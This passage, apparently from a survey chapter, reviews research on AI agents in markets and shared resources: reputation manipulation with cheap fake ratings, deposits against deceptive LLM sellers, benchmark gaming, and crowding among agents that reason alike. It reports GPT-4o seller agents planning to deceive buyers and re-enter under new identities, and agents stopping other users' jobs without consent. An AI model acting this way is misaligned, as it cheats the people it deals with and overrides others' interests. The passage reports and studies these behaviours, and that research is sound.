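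Using the median would block this trick, because one extreme rating barely moves it. But an attacker could then outnumber the honest reviewers with fake ones. Fake ratings cost roughly a quarter of a cent each on Base, so 1,553 of them would cost about $4. A better formula therefore can't solve the problem while fake reviewers are almost free.

Agents can instead count only reviews from reviewers they have reason to trust. The standard's designers expect other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues report that these services don't exist yet. Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025) provide some support for this approach in *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*. They simulated a market with 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers of industrial data and compared five scoring rules. Prices matched quality best under PeerTrust, a rule that gives more weight to credible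 reviewers. However, if most agents used the same service to judge reviewers, that service would become the main target for manipulation.

More ratings have not necessarily made the system more reliable. ASPERN's online dashboard, *Where anyone was rated*, covers about 913,000 ratings and attributes 34% of them to ten addresses. About 92% of rated agents have only one reviewer, so that reviewer's ratings can't be compared with anyone else's.

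ERC-8004 identities are also tokens that their owners can sell. Since the ratings stay with the identity when it is sold, a cheat could buy a good reputation instead of spending months building one. In the simplified test, *T* would fall to 0 and *K* would be the price of the purchased identity.

The validation registry could reduce dependence on ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains, so high-stakes jobs lacked the protection intended for them. These findings apply to a system that anyone can join. A marketplace that verifies sellers and purchases could have much more reliable ratings.

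### Ratings and deposits in simulated markets

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deposits improve on ratings alone. Copies of GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. In each round, sellers chose their products' true and advertised quality, while the platform fixed the prices. A seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality product, $1 from an honest low-quality one, and $6 from a low-quality product sold as high-quality. The deceived buyer lost $4. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and left a thumbs up or down, which became public after a delay.

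In half of the main experiment, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if the claim was false, turning the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, a false claim with a deposit earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. Honestly selling a high-quality product earns more when buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

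The option of a deposit helped both buyers and sellers. Averaged over five runs, false sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 while total sales rose from 357 to 462, so false sales fell from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by 32%, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. With so few runs and only one model, the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Sellers were also asked about their plans before they acted. With ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63% intended to return under a new identity, and 43% planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings were visible. Despite these plans, most sales in the same kind of market were honest.

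Lei and colleagues then sent sellers messages about higher platform fees, heavy debts or a price war. With deposits available, false sales averaged 0 under the fee messages and 1 under the debt messages, compared with 7 to 10 without deposits. Deposits made little difference under the price-war messages, with 8.0 false sales when they were available and 9.8 when they were not.

This is weak evidence that deposits fail in a price war, because prices were fixed and the war existed only in the messages. Sellers could also talk to each other in these tests, unlike in the main experiment, and they made far fewer false sales than in that experiment even without deposits. The conversations may have changed the sellers' behaviour more than the threats did.

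#### When buyers can't judge the work

Deposits worked well partly because buyers always found out what they had bought, but buyers of intellectual work often don't. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulated a market where clients had to judge the work themselves. Each of its 25 agents combined one of five small language models with one of five skills, such as coding or data science. Each agent received tasks that it had to hire others to do, and it could also bid for other agents' tasks. The winning bidder was guaranteed half its bid. The client then inspected the work, without seeing its true score, and decided how much of the other half to pay. Clients and contractors had separate records of what they had paid and received.

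Over 24 rounds and ten repetitions, the market's value per completed task, after computing costs, was 1.58 times that of agents that did their own tasks. But clients were bad at judging mediocre work. For tasks that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was 0.16. Clients also paid less than 95% of the winning bid for 14% of adequate work. A contractor's record therefore reflected its clients' mistakes as well as its own performance.

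Agents that had paid well as clients tended to finish richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reputation helped punish clients who underpaid. The correlation could also arise because richer agents found it easier to pay in full.

Two changes to the rules made the market worse or brought no clear benefit:

- **Showing which model each agent used.** Agents began to trade mainly with others that ran on the same model family, and trade between families fell sharply. The quality of the work and the agents' wealth didn't improve. A shared model is an easy signal to use, but it tells a client little about whether the contractor has the right skill.
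- **Replacing agents faster.** The standard market removed the poorest agent every six rounds and copied the richest. A harsher version removed three agents every three rounds, and both quality and wealth fell.

The cheating test suggests that faster replacement did harm partly because an agent that may soon disappear has less future profit to lose. The harsher rule removed an average of 4% of agents per round, and a 4% risk of removal in each period would lower the earlier threshold from $132 to about $97. But the experiment can't separate this effect from others, such as the loss of established trading relationships.

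Telling agents to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce payment disputes. This makes sense if many disputes came from poor judgement, since an honest client that misjudges good work will still underpay for it.

### Benchmarks as shared trust signals

Customers who have never used a model often rely on its benchmark scores, and thousands of other customers see the same scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated how this affects a market. Over 40 monthly rounds, six companies developed models, 13 benchmarks ranked them, and 51 groups of customers chose among them. Language models made the decisions for the companies, a regulator and funders, while the customers followed fixed rules. The companies inferred from their scores which skills the benchmarks rewarded and invested accordingly.

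The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched most closely. They then kept the test questions secret, a common defence against companies that train for the test. Compared with fully public tests, secrecy narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks but widened it on three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). Those three gaps widened in all ten runs with language models.

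The gaps widened because the secret tests in this simulation weighted each skill slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge. A public medical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning would give it about 0.61. If the secret version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. Companies in the simulation had invested heavily in reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, so a shift toward reasoning raised all their scores.

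When the secret tests used the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. The finding applies only to secret tests that measure a different mix of skills from the public ones. Dave and colleagues didn't check whether real secret tests do, and they present the result as a hypothesis. It is still a useful warning that a secret test can be harder to cheat on than a public one but less useful to customers as a guide.

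Shared signals can also destroy trust quickly. In one run, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical incident. The news reached every group of customers at once, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later. By the end, the company had about 68% of the market again. One run can't show how typical such a collapse is, but customers would probably have left more gradually if each had relied on their own experience.

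## Sharing limited capacity when agents think alike

Even a trustworthy provider can run out of capacity, as the favourite did in the freight market, so agents that agree on which provider is best may still need to choose different ones. This is hard for agents that reason alike, because whatever leads one agent to a provider tends to lead the others there too.

### Congestion games

In a congestion game, an option gets worse as more participants choose it, as with the two hosts earlier whose response times rose with their number of users. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every such game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody needs to choose at random. Imagine the agents joining their hosts one by one, and add up the wait each would find on arrival. When an agent moves to a host where it waits two seconds less, this total falls by exactly two seconds. The total can't fall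 forever, so agents that move one at a time, and only when they gain, must eventually stop at an equilibrium. The argument fails if many agents move at once.

An equilibrium can still waste everyone's time. In an example from 1920 by the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers can take a wide road that always needs one hour or a narrow road that needs *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and the average trip lasts one hour. The average for any split is

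*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1,

which is lowest at *x* = 1/2. Half the drivers would then need half an hour and the other half an hour, for an average of 3/4. But anyone on the wide road could save time by switching, so the better split doesn't last. According to *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, this ratio of 4/3 between the equilibrium and the optimum is the worst possible in any network where delays rise in a straight line with traffic.

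Pigou's drivers respond perfectly to each other, and the loss comes entirely from their incentives. Agents that think alike may not even reach the equilibrium. The economist Brian Arthur described this problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Suppose 100 people decide separately each Thursday whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if no more than 60 come. If they all use the same forecast, it will be wrong, because everyone will go if it predicts 60 or fewer visitors and nobody will go if it predicts more.

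People can do much better when their forecasts differ. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) considers a case where 70% of the forecasts in use predict a crowd for a long time. Only about 30 people then come, which discredits those forecasts and favours the ones that predicted about 30. Individuals keep switching forecasts, but the overall mix becomes stable.

In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and the players on the smaller side win.

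### Why random choice is hard to beat

Suppose 1,000 agents choose between two hosts with room for 500 each, and every agent flips a coin. About 95% of the time, each host will get between 468 and 532 agents. The agents don't need to exchange messages or know how many others there are.

Reasoning can easily make the split worse. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the number at each host has a standard deviation of

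½√(*N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)),

where *N* is the number of agents. With 1,000 independent agents this is about 16. A correlation of just 0.01, which would be almost impossible to notice in any pair of agents, raises it to 52, and the range widens to between 395 and 605.

Random choice needs the right odds, and it still wastes some capacity in small groups. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents a choice between two servers, one with room for six jobs and one with room for two. A perfect assignment would complete eight jobs. If each agent independently chooses the larger server with the same probability, the average peaks at 7.40 jobs, at a probability of about 74%. None of the five models tested reached that average once all the agents knew that the larger server was working. With four of the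 models, nearly every agent chose that server, and the group completed about six jobs.

Language models also struggle to give different answers in simpler tasks. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When rewarded for answering differently from a partner, two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, and two copies of a model gave the same answer 27% of the time. The models did better when they first listed many valid answers and then picked one at random, or when their partner was a different model. Changing a setting to make their output more random also helped, but the models still did worse than people even at extreme values.

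Some newer models can choose a different action from one other copy of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in games without communication and told each copy that the others ran the same model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every type of two-player game. But several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different actions.

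It isn't clear how the two stronger models managed this. The set-up labels the copies Player 1 and Player 2, and a copy that knew its number could use it to pick a role. But Sinishaw and colleagues also state that the copies had no such number. They left these two models out of the games with four to six agents because of cost. In the congestion games of that size, eight of the 11 open-weight models fell below the benchmark even with only two actions to choose from.

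### How a better model loses its advantage

A company might hope that a stronger model will find the uncrowded option before its competitors do. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) examines how much a stronger model helps when competitors can use it too. In the paper's minority game, some agents run a stronger model and the rest run a weaker one. After any given series of results, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, each picking it with probability ½ + *ε*. A larger *ε* makes the crowd easier to predict and exploit. Each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability *q*, which measures its reliability.

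On average, a weaker agent adds (½ + *ε*) − (½ − *ε*) = 2*ε* to the leaning side's lead, and a stronger agent takes away *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. If *f* is the share of agents with the stronger model, the lead per agent is

*D* = 2*ε*(1 − *f*) − (2*q* − 1)*f*.

As long as *D* is positive, the leaning side is the crowded one and the stronger agents are right to avoid it. The lead disappears at

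*f*\* = 2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1).

With *ε* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, this share is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. In a population of 1,000, the 750 weaker agents then give their favoured side a lead of 150, and the 250 stronger agents cancel it. If a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, a stronger agent averages +0.6 points per round and a weaker one −0.2 when the stronger agents' share is below 25%.

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 agents have the stronger model. Of the weaker agents, 300 choose the leaning side and 200 choose the other. If the stronger agents herd, meaning that each keeps following the same rule, 400 of them join those 200. The side expected to be quieter then has 600 agents and loses. The stronger agents average −0.6 and the weaker ones +0.2, so the better model is now a disadvantage.

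If the stronger agents could share the quiet side, only 300 of them would go there, filling it to about half the population. The other 200 would lose, but the stronger agents would average +0.2, compared with −0.2 for the weaker agents. In this best case, when *f* is above *f*\*, the stronger agents' advantage is 2*ε*/*f*, which shrinks as more agents adopt the model but never turns negative.

Under herding, a more reliable model loses its advantage sooner. Raising *q* from 0.8 to 1 lowers *f*\* from 25% to about 17% and makes the losses beyond that point larger. Even with perfect sharing, greater reliability brings no benefit above *f*\*, because the room on the quiet side depends only on the weaker agents.

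#### The pilot with 11 agents

Chong and colleagues ran a small test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results. They estimated *ε* at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737 from the populations that had either no stronger agent or one. These values give an *f*\* of 14%. The table shows the stronger model's average payoff per round minus the weaker model's.

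| Stronger agents out of 11 | Measured | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share | Predicted if they follow a common rule unrelated to the crowd | Measured with private random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (9%) | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| 2 (18%) | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 3 (27%) | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| 6 (55%) | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 | −0.24 |

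The advantage was gone with two stronger agents and reversed with six, much as we would expect from herding. The measured threshold of 13% was close to the predicted 14%, but this means little because a test this small could have produced predictions anywhere from 7% to 25%. Each result comes from one to three runs with one pair of models.

Here too, agents flipping coins would have been competitive. Eleven of them would lose an average of about 0.25 points each per round, because the larger side always loses. A population of only weaker agents lost 0.26 points per agent per round, and one of only stronger agents lost 0.40.

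The reversal doesn't show that the stronger model read the crowd. Six of 11 agents are a majority on whichever side they choose, so they will usually lose if they tend to choose together for any reason. The predicted difference for agents sharing a rule unrelated to the crowd is −0.28, almost the same as under herding. A lone stronger agent is a better test because it gains an advantage only if it avoids the crowd. Its measured advantage was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.13, which is too large to tell whether it did. The stronger agents chose against the crowd's lean 54% of the time, about midway between the 60% expected if they were reading it and the 50% expected if they weren't.

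In a second version, every agent also got a private random number that it could use or ignore. The stronger agents' choices became less correlated at two of the three shares where this could be measured, but they didn't regain their advantage, and even the lone agent lost its advantage. The agents hardly used the number to randomize their choices. Only 58% of the stronger agents' choices matched the rule of picking side A whenever the number was below one half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

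### Whether more intelligence makes crowding worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran on six very small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. The study compared five populations, from a simple one without learning to a mixed one whose members learned and formed groups. The simplest population had the fewest overloads when there was room for fewer than about half the agents. When there was room for more, the most sophisticated populations had the fewest.

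But Johnson's program had given the agents in the simplest population the right access rate, so they were not just unintelligent agents trying to solve the same problem as the others. Each one flipped a coin weighted to the ratio of capacity to agents. With room for two of the seven, it tried to use the resource two sevenths of the time. The agents in the other populations had neither the capacity nor the number of agents to work from.

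The learning and the groups also came from code outside the language models. Each model read a list of past attendance figures and predicted the next one. The program turned that prediction into a probability *x* that there would be room. It then made the agent try to use the resource with probability

*px* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*),

where *p* is the agent's disposition. An agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. Learning changed *p*, while the language model itself stayed the same.

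This design largely explains the crossover. In the two most sophisticated populations, the seven dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If the models' forecasts agree, the expected number of attempts is 3.5*x* + 3.5(1 − *x*), which is 3.5 whatever the forecast or the capacity. Overload will then be common when capacity is below 3.5 and rare when it is above. Learning later changes the dispositions. In the population with groups, however, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a loner, and attendance stayed around three or four even when there was room for more. Overload at high capacity was therefore low partly because the agents left places empty.

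Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. With room for one agent, the population with groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. The winners in an overloaded round are the agents that stayed away, so at least nine tenths of those wins must have come from correctly expecting an overload and staying away.

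#### Tests with larger models

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested commercial models that made their own decisions and knew both the capacity and the number of agents. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, compared with the 31.25% expected if each agent had decided by flipping a coin.

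The coin is the right benchmark for an operator who wants to avoid overload, but the agents' instructions were to maximise their own payoff. An agent won by going when there was room or by staying home when there was an overload. Going therefore wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying wins if all three go. If exactly two go, the agent loses either way. When everyone goes with the same probability *p*, nobody gains by changing it if

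(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³.

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.65, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to self-interested random players under this rule, and only the larger models were clearly worse. The scoring explains most of the gap between the smaller models and the coin.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge another weakness in the comparison by size. Besides using different models, their 43 runs varied the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness, which may explain part of the result. Personality had a large effect. When three large models competed for one place, overload ranged from 25% when they were told to be cautious to 89% when they were told to be optimistic. Caution also had a drawback, since many of the agents that rarely asked for the resource went dozens of rounds without getting it.

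These studies show that crowding can happen even with capable models, but not that the models' intelligence causes it. In the two-player games of Sinishaw and colleagues, the strongest models were much better than the small ones at avoiding each other.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested larger and more realistic tasks where agents could also talk to each other. In some runs each user had their own agent, and in others a single coordinator served everyone. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for adding code to a project, or a group order or booking. The table gives the results for the first three as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

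| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5, one coordinator | Claude Opus 5, one agent per user | Claude Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

Paliskara and colleagues measured whether group orders and bookings met one user's special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met such requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

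Much of this loss had causes other than agents rushing to the same place. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to 16 users. In the code queue, nobody made sure that the most valuable work went first. With group orders, the agent placing the order had usually been sent the special request, but it received the message before ordering in only 47–67% of cases.

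These failures had different causes, so they needed different fixes. For the computing budget, adding an agent that advised or directed the others helped at every group size. In the code queue, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority worked about as well as adding a leader. For group orders, the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 had failed. Letting only one lead agent place the order fixed 47% of them, hardly more than the 46% fixed by simply trying again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%.

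Separate agents don't always do worse than a coordinator. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent bookings and using information from other callers raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%. The coordinator, which didn't get these instructions, stayed at 84%.

The group's score can also hide conflicts between users. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs where this happened usually scored higher. A firm might accept this among its own staff, but competing companies would not.

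### Choosing a way to share

Crowding isn't always worth preventing. If all nine agents in the test by Ezaki and colleagues choose the server with room for six, they lose two completed jobs compared with the best split. With only six agents, or with a second round before the deadline, every job gets done anyway. In general, if *n* jobs are waiting, the two servers can handle *a* and *b* jobs per round, and *h* rounds remain, the loss from sending everyone to the first server is

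min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*).

When this is positive, randomisation is often the cheapest remedy. Its main difficulty is choosing the rate. Chong and colleagues show that stronger agents above *f*\* keep a positive payoff only if they replace more than

1 − 2*ε*(1 − *f*) / ((2*q* − 1)*f*)

of their choices with coin flips. With the earlier values of *ε* and *q*, the required rate is 22% when 30% of agents have the stronger model, 67% when half do and 96% when nine tenths do. A fixed rate of 50% would only delay the reversal, from a share of 25% to one of 40%. The agents therefore need an estimate of how many others use their model, which the model's developer is more likely to have than any one user. Chong and colleagues suggest that agents could instead randomise more after recent losses, but they haven't tested this.

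Giving agents different inputs can help even when they aren't told what the inputs are for. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a number with no stated purpose. Groups completed 7.25 jobs on average when their agents had different numbers and 5.12 when they all had the same one. The agents chose the larger server about equally often in both cases, so the improvement came from agents within each group spreading out across the servers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved in a similar way, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna hardly changed.

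Exact instructions made some models more reliable but did not help others. When a rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and all others to the larger one, Sol and Haiku followed it perfectly and completed 7.46 jobs. A looser rule, which let the other agents choose, lowered Luna's result from 6.25 to 5.25 because too many of those agents also picked the smaller server. Having ordinary software draw the number and make the final choice would be safer, and Mori and Johnson also recommend adding randomness after the model finishes reasoning.

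Assigned slots remove the remaining waste. The 100 people in the El Farol problem could form five groups of 20, with three groups going each Thursday in rotation. Exactly 60 people would go each week, and each person would go three weeks out of five. But someone has to keep the list of members, and an owner who registers 500 fake agents would get 500 places in the rotation. Slots also go to waste when their holders don't need them.

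Prices let agents with urgent jobs go first. On Pigou's roads, a toll worth half an hour of a driver's time would make both roads equally attractive when half the drivers use each. Average travel time would fall to 3/4 of an hour, but drivers on the narrow road would also pay the toll, so every driver's travel time and toll would still add up to the equivalent of one hour. The toll collector would receive the whole gain unless it returned the money. A toll also doesn't stop drivers from all switching roads at once. When the narrow road is empty, its travel time and toll add up to only half an hour, and if every driver responds to that, the road fills. An auction for a fixed number of places avoids this rush, though it favours principals with more money.

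A central allocator can weigh capacity, urgency and everyone's needs together, which is why the coordinator did so well in most of the tests by Paliskara and colleagues. It also has the problems of a shared router, since the owner may favour its own products and one fault can affect every user. The users in those tests described their needs honestly, but if a real allocator serves the most urgent request first, every agent has a reason to call its principal's request urgent. Competing users would probably need a limit on such claims, such as a few priority requests per month.

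## How shared information synchronises agents

A platform that can't assign places to agents can still tell them where there is room. This information helps any single agent that acts on it. But when thousands of agents receive it at the same time and react the same way, they can overload one option and leave the others idle, even if the information is accurate.

### Rushing to the server that was idle a moment ago

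Suppose a status page shows how many jobs are waiting at each of 100 servers and updates once a minute. If every new job goes to the server with the shortest listed queue, all the jobs that arrive between updates go to the same server. By the next update, that server may have the longest queue, and new jobs all go to a different one.

*How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) compares this to a supermarket announcing that aisle 7 is now open, after which aisle 7 often has the longest queue. In simulations with 100 servers, joining the shortest listed queue was the best rule when the list was current. When the servers were busy, even a short delay in updating the list made this rule worse than choosing a server at random.

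A better rule is to pick two servers at random and join the shorter of their listed queues. A server that looks idle can then attract at most 2% of jobs, because it is an option for only that share. Comparing more servers weakens this protection. Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026), in *Balanced allocation*, simulated 1,000 servers running at 95% of capacity. With current information, the average queue was 3.24 jobs when each job compared two servers and 2.11 when it compared four. With the most outdated information tested, queues were longer with four servers (7.42) than with two (5.88). Random choice gave about 19 in both cases.

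The same thing happens when the information is current but customers take time to arrive. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (He, Yang and Yu, 2025) gives the example of two service stations, each 100 minutes away. About two customers set out every minute, and each heads for the station with fewer customers at that moment. Because nobody can see the customers already on the road, the crowd swings from one station to the other, and the average wait is nearly three times as long as it would be without the journey. The paper proposes sending customers to the stations at random, in proportion to capacity, and steering only a small extra fraction to the shorter queue. *PSP* (2026) describes similar swings in data-centre networks, even though the reports there are only microseconds old.

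Language-model agents can fall into the same pattern. Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna one job each and a choice between two servers, one that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. All 16 first chose the larger server. When the agents could see the previous round's requests and rejections, the ten rejected agents all moved to the idle smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that round all returned to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. The jobs took four rounds, although the two servers could have finished them in two. When agents couldn't see the previous round's requests and rejections, those rejected mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

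### One warning on two roads

Reports can also synchronise agents by prompting them all to make the same guess about what the others will do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini that commuted on two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* drivers choose a road, each of them needs

20 + 80*n*/*N*

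minutes. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, while a road with nearly all the traffic takes almost 100.

Each run lasted 60 simulated days, and the agents were assigned roads at random on the first day. They saw their own choices and travel times for the past five days, and their instructions were to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The four versions differed only in the morning broadcast, and each had ten runs.

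| Morning broadcast | Agents taking the road that was quieter the day before | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 69% | 71 |
| A tip naming the quieter road | 54% | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 |

If a fraction *p* of the drivers use one road, the average travel time is

*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)²,

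so the cost depends only on how far the split is from even. Agents flipping coins would have averaged 60.8 minutes, which is better than any of the four groups.

Without a broadcast, the agents' own experience still synchronised them. On the second day of one run, 29 agents took the slower road and 21 took the other. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 on one road and two on the other. After that, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning.

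The tip alone worked best because about half the agents followed it, which left little overcrowding for a warning to prevent. The warning said that many drivers were expected to switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested. Almost every agent stayed away, which made the forecast false. The researchers analysed the agents' stated reasons in only one run. Of those reasons, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such statements aren't reliable evidence of how a model decides.

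The resulting split is not a Nash equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the busy road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. Any one of the 47 that switched alone would become the fourth driver on the quiet road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes a day. Although the broadcast identified the quiet road every morning, only about 7% of agents changed roads on a typical day. All ten groups were still stuck at day 100 in extended runs.

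Adding the previous day's travel times to the broadcast shortened travel time in one case and lengthened it in another. With the warning, the share of agents taking the quieter road rose from 4% to 13%, and travel time fell from 95 to 86 minutes. With the tip alone, the share rose too far, from 54% to 82%, and travel time increased from 64 to 80 minutes.

When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times on day 31, at least 96% of agents took the quieter road that morning, so habit had not been keeping them on the busier one. The switch moved the traffic jam to the other road, but over days 36 to 50 the average travel time fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. In groups that changed from travel times to the warning, no agent took the quieter road the next morning.

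#### Warning only some of the agents

Because plain travel times attract too many agents to the quieter road and the warning attracts too few, a mixture can do better than either. If a fraction *x* of the agents receive the warning and the rest receive travel times, and each group behaves as it did on its own, the share taking the quieter road is

0.695(1 − *x*) + 0.038*x*.

This equals one half when *x* is about 0.30. In tests with 20 agents, travel time was 71 minutes when none received the warning, 65 when five did, 69 when ten did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all did. The best result was near the predicted mixture, but the agents used the roads less evenly than the formula implies, so the two groups probably affected each other's behaviour. In the main experiment, the tip alone had worked about as well without dividing the agents.

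#### Other models

The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the quieter road more, but it added only about three minutes to Haiku's travel time and about five to Gemini's. Both models already avoided the road when they received the tip alone, and only about a quarter of agents followed the tip.

Reasoning shortened GPT-5.4 mini's travel times but did not solve the problem. With the warning, its average travel time was 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium effort, compared with 92 in matching runs without reasoning. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road in all ten runs, with or without the warning. Luna's agents therefore took 92 minutes when given the tip that had produced GPT-5.4 mini's best result.

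### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the road game in twelve groups of 20. Travel times averaged 62.0 minutes with the plain figures and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about what coin flips would give. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 73 and 96 minutes respectively in groups of the same size. The comparison is not exact, since only the people received a bonus for short journeys.

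People probably did better because they differed from each other. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and most kept the same tendency throughout the game. The average person took the quieter road 51% of the time. Under the warning, 98 of 100 AI agents took the quieter road on fewer than a tenth of days.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with AI agents. Everyone received the tip and warning, and the people knew that some drivers were AI but not how many.

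| Group of 20 | People taking the quieter road | People's travel time (minutes) | Agents' travel time (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people increasingly took it. The people did this without knowing how many agents there were, as their guesses of the AI share averaged between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

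With 15 agents in the group, the five people had reduced the average travel time almost as far as they could. If all 15 agents use one road and all five people use the other, the agents need 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people need 40, for an average of 70. The group averaged 71 minutes, much better than the 96 of an all-agent group, but the agents bore nearly all the remaining delay. If those agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have had longer trips because they delegated the decision, and no one could have seen this from the group average.

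### A server that recovers before its status report

Agents may need shared information to notice that something has changed, so withholding it isn't a general solution. In another experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, 16 agents had four rounds to complete one job each. The smaller server could process two jobs per round. The larger one was down for two rounds and could then process six per round. The status report was two rounds old, so the larger server still appeared to be down when the agents made their last decision.

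The request and rejection figures that had synchronised Luna's agents helped here. With one version of the report, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74% of deadlines without those figures and 20% with them, because they showed that a job had succeeded on the supposedly broken server.

A 69-word explanation also helped agents discover the recovery. It described how the larger server might start out unavailable, recover once and then stay available, but did not include when this would happen. In one version of the test, Luna's missed deadlines fell from 61% to 7% with the explanation, but only to 52% with a reminder of similar length about the existing rules.

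To study discovery separately, the researchers started some groups from a fixed history in which every agent had used the smaller server. No agent tried the larger server without the explanation. When agents had the explanation, the result depended on the report's layout. About 1% of Luna's and Haiku's agents tried the larger server when the report was compact, but 58% of Luna's and 99% of Haiku's did when a longer layout gave each server's figures their own timestamp and marked them as delayed.

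#### From discovery to crowding

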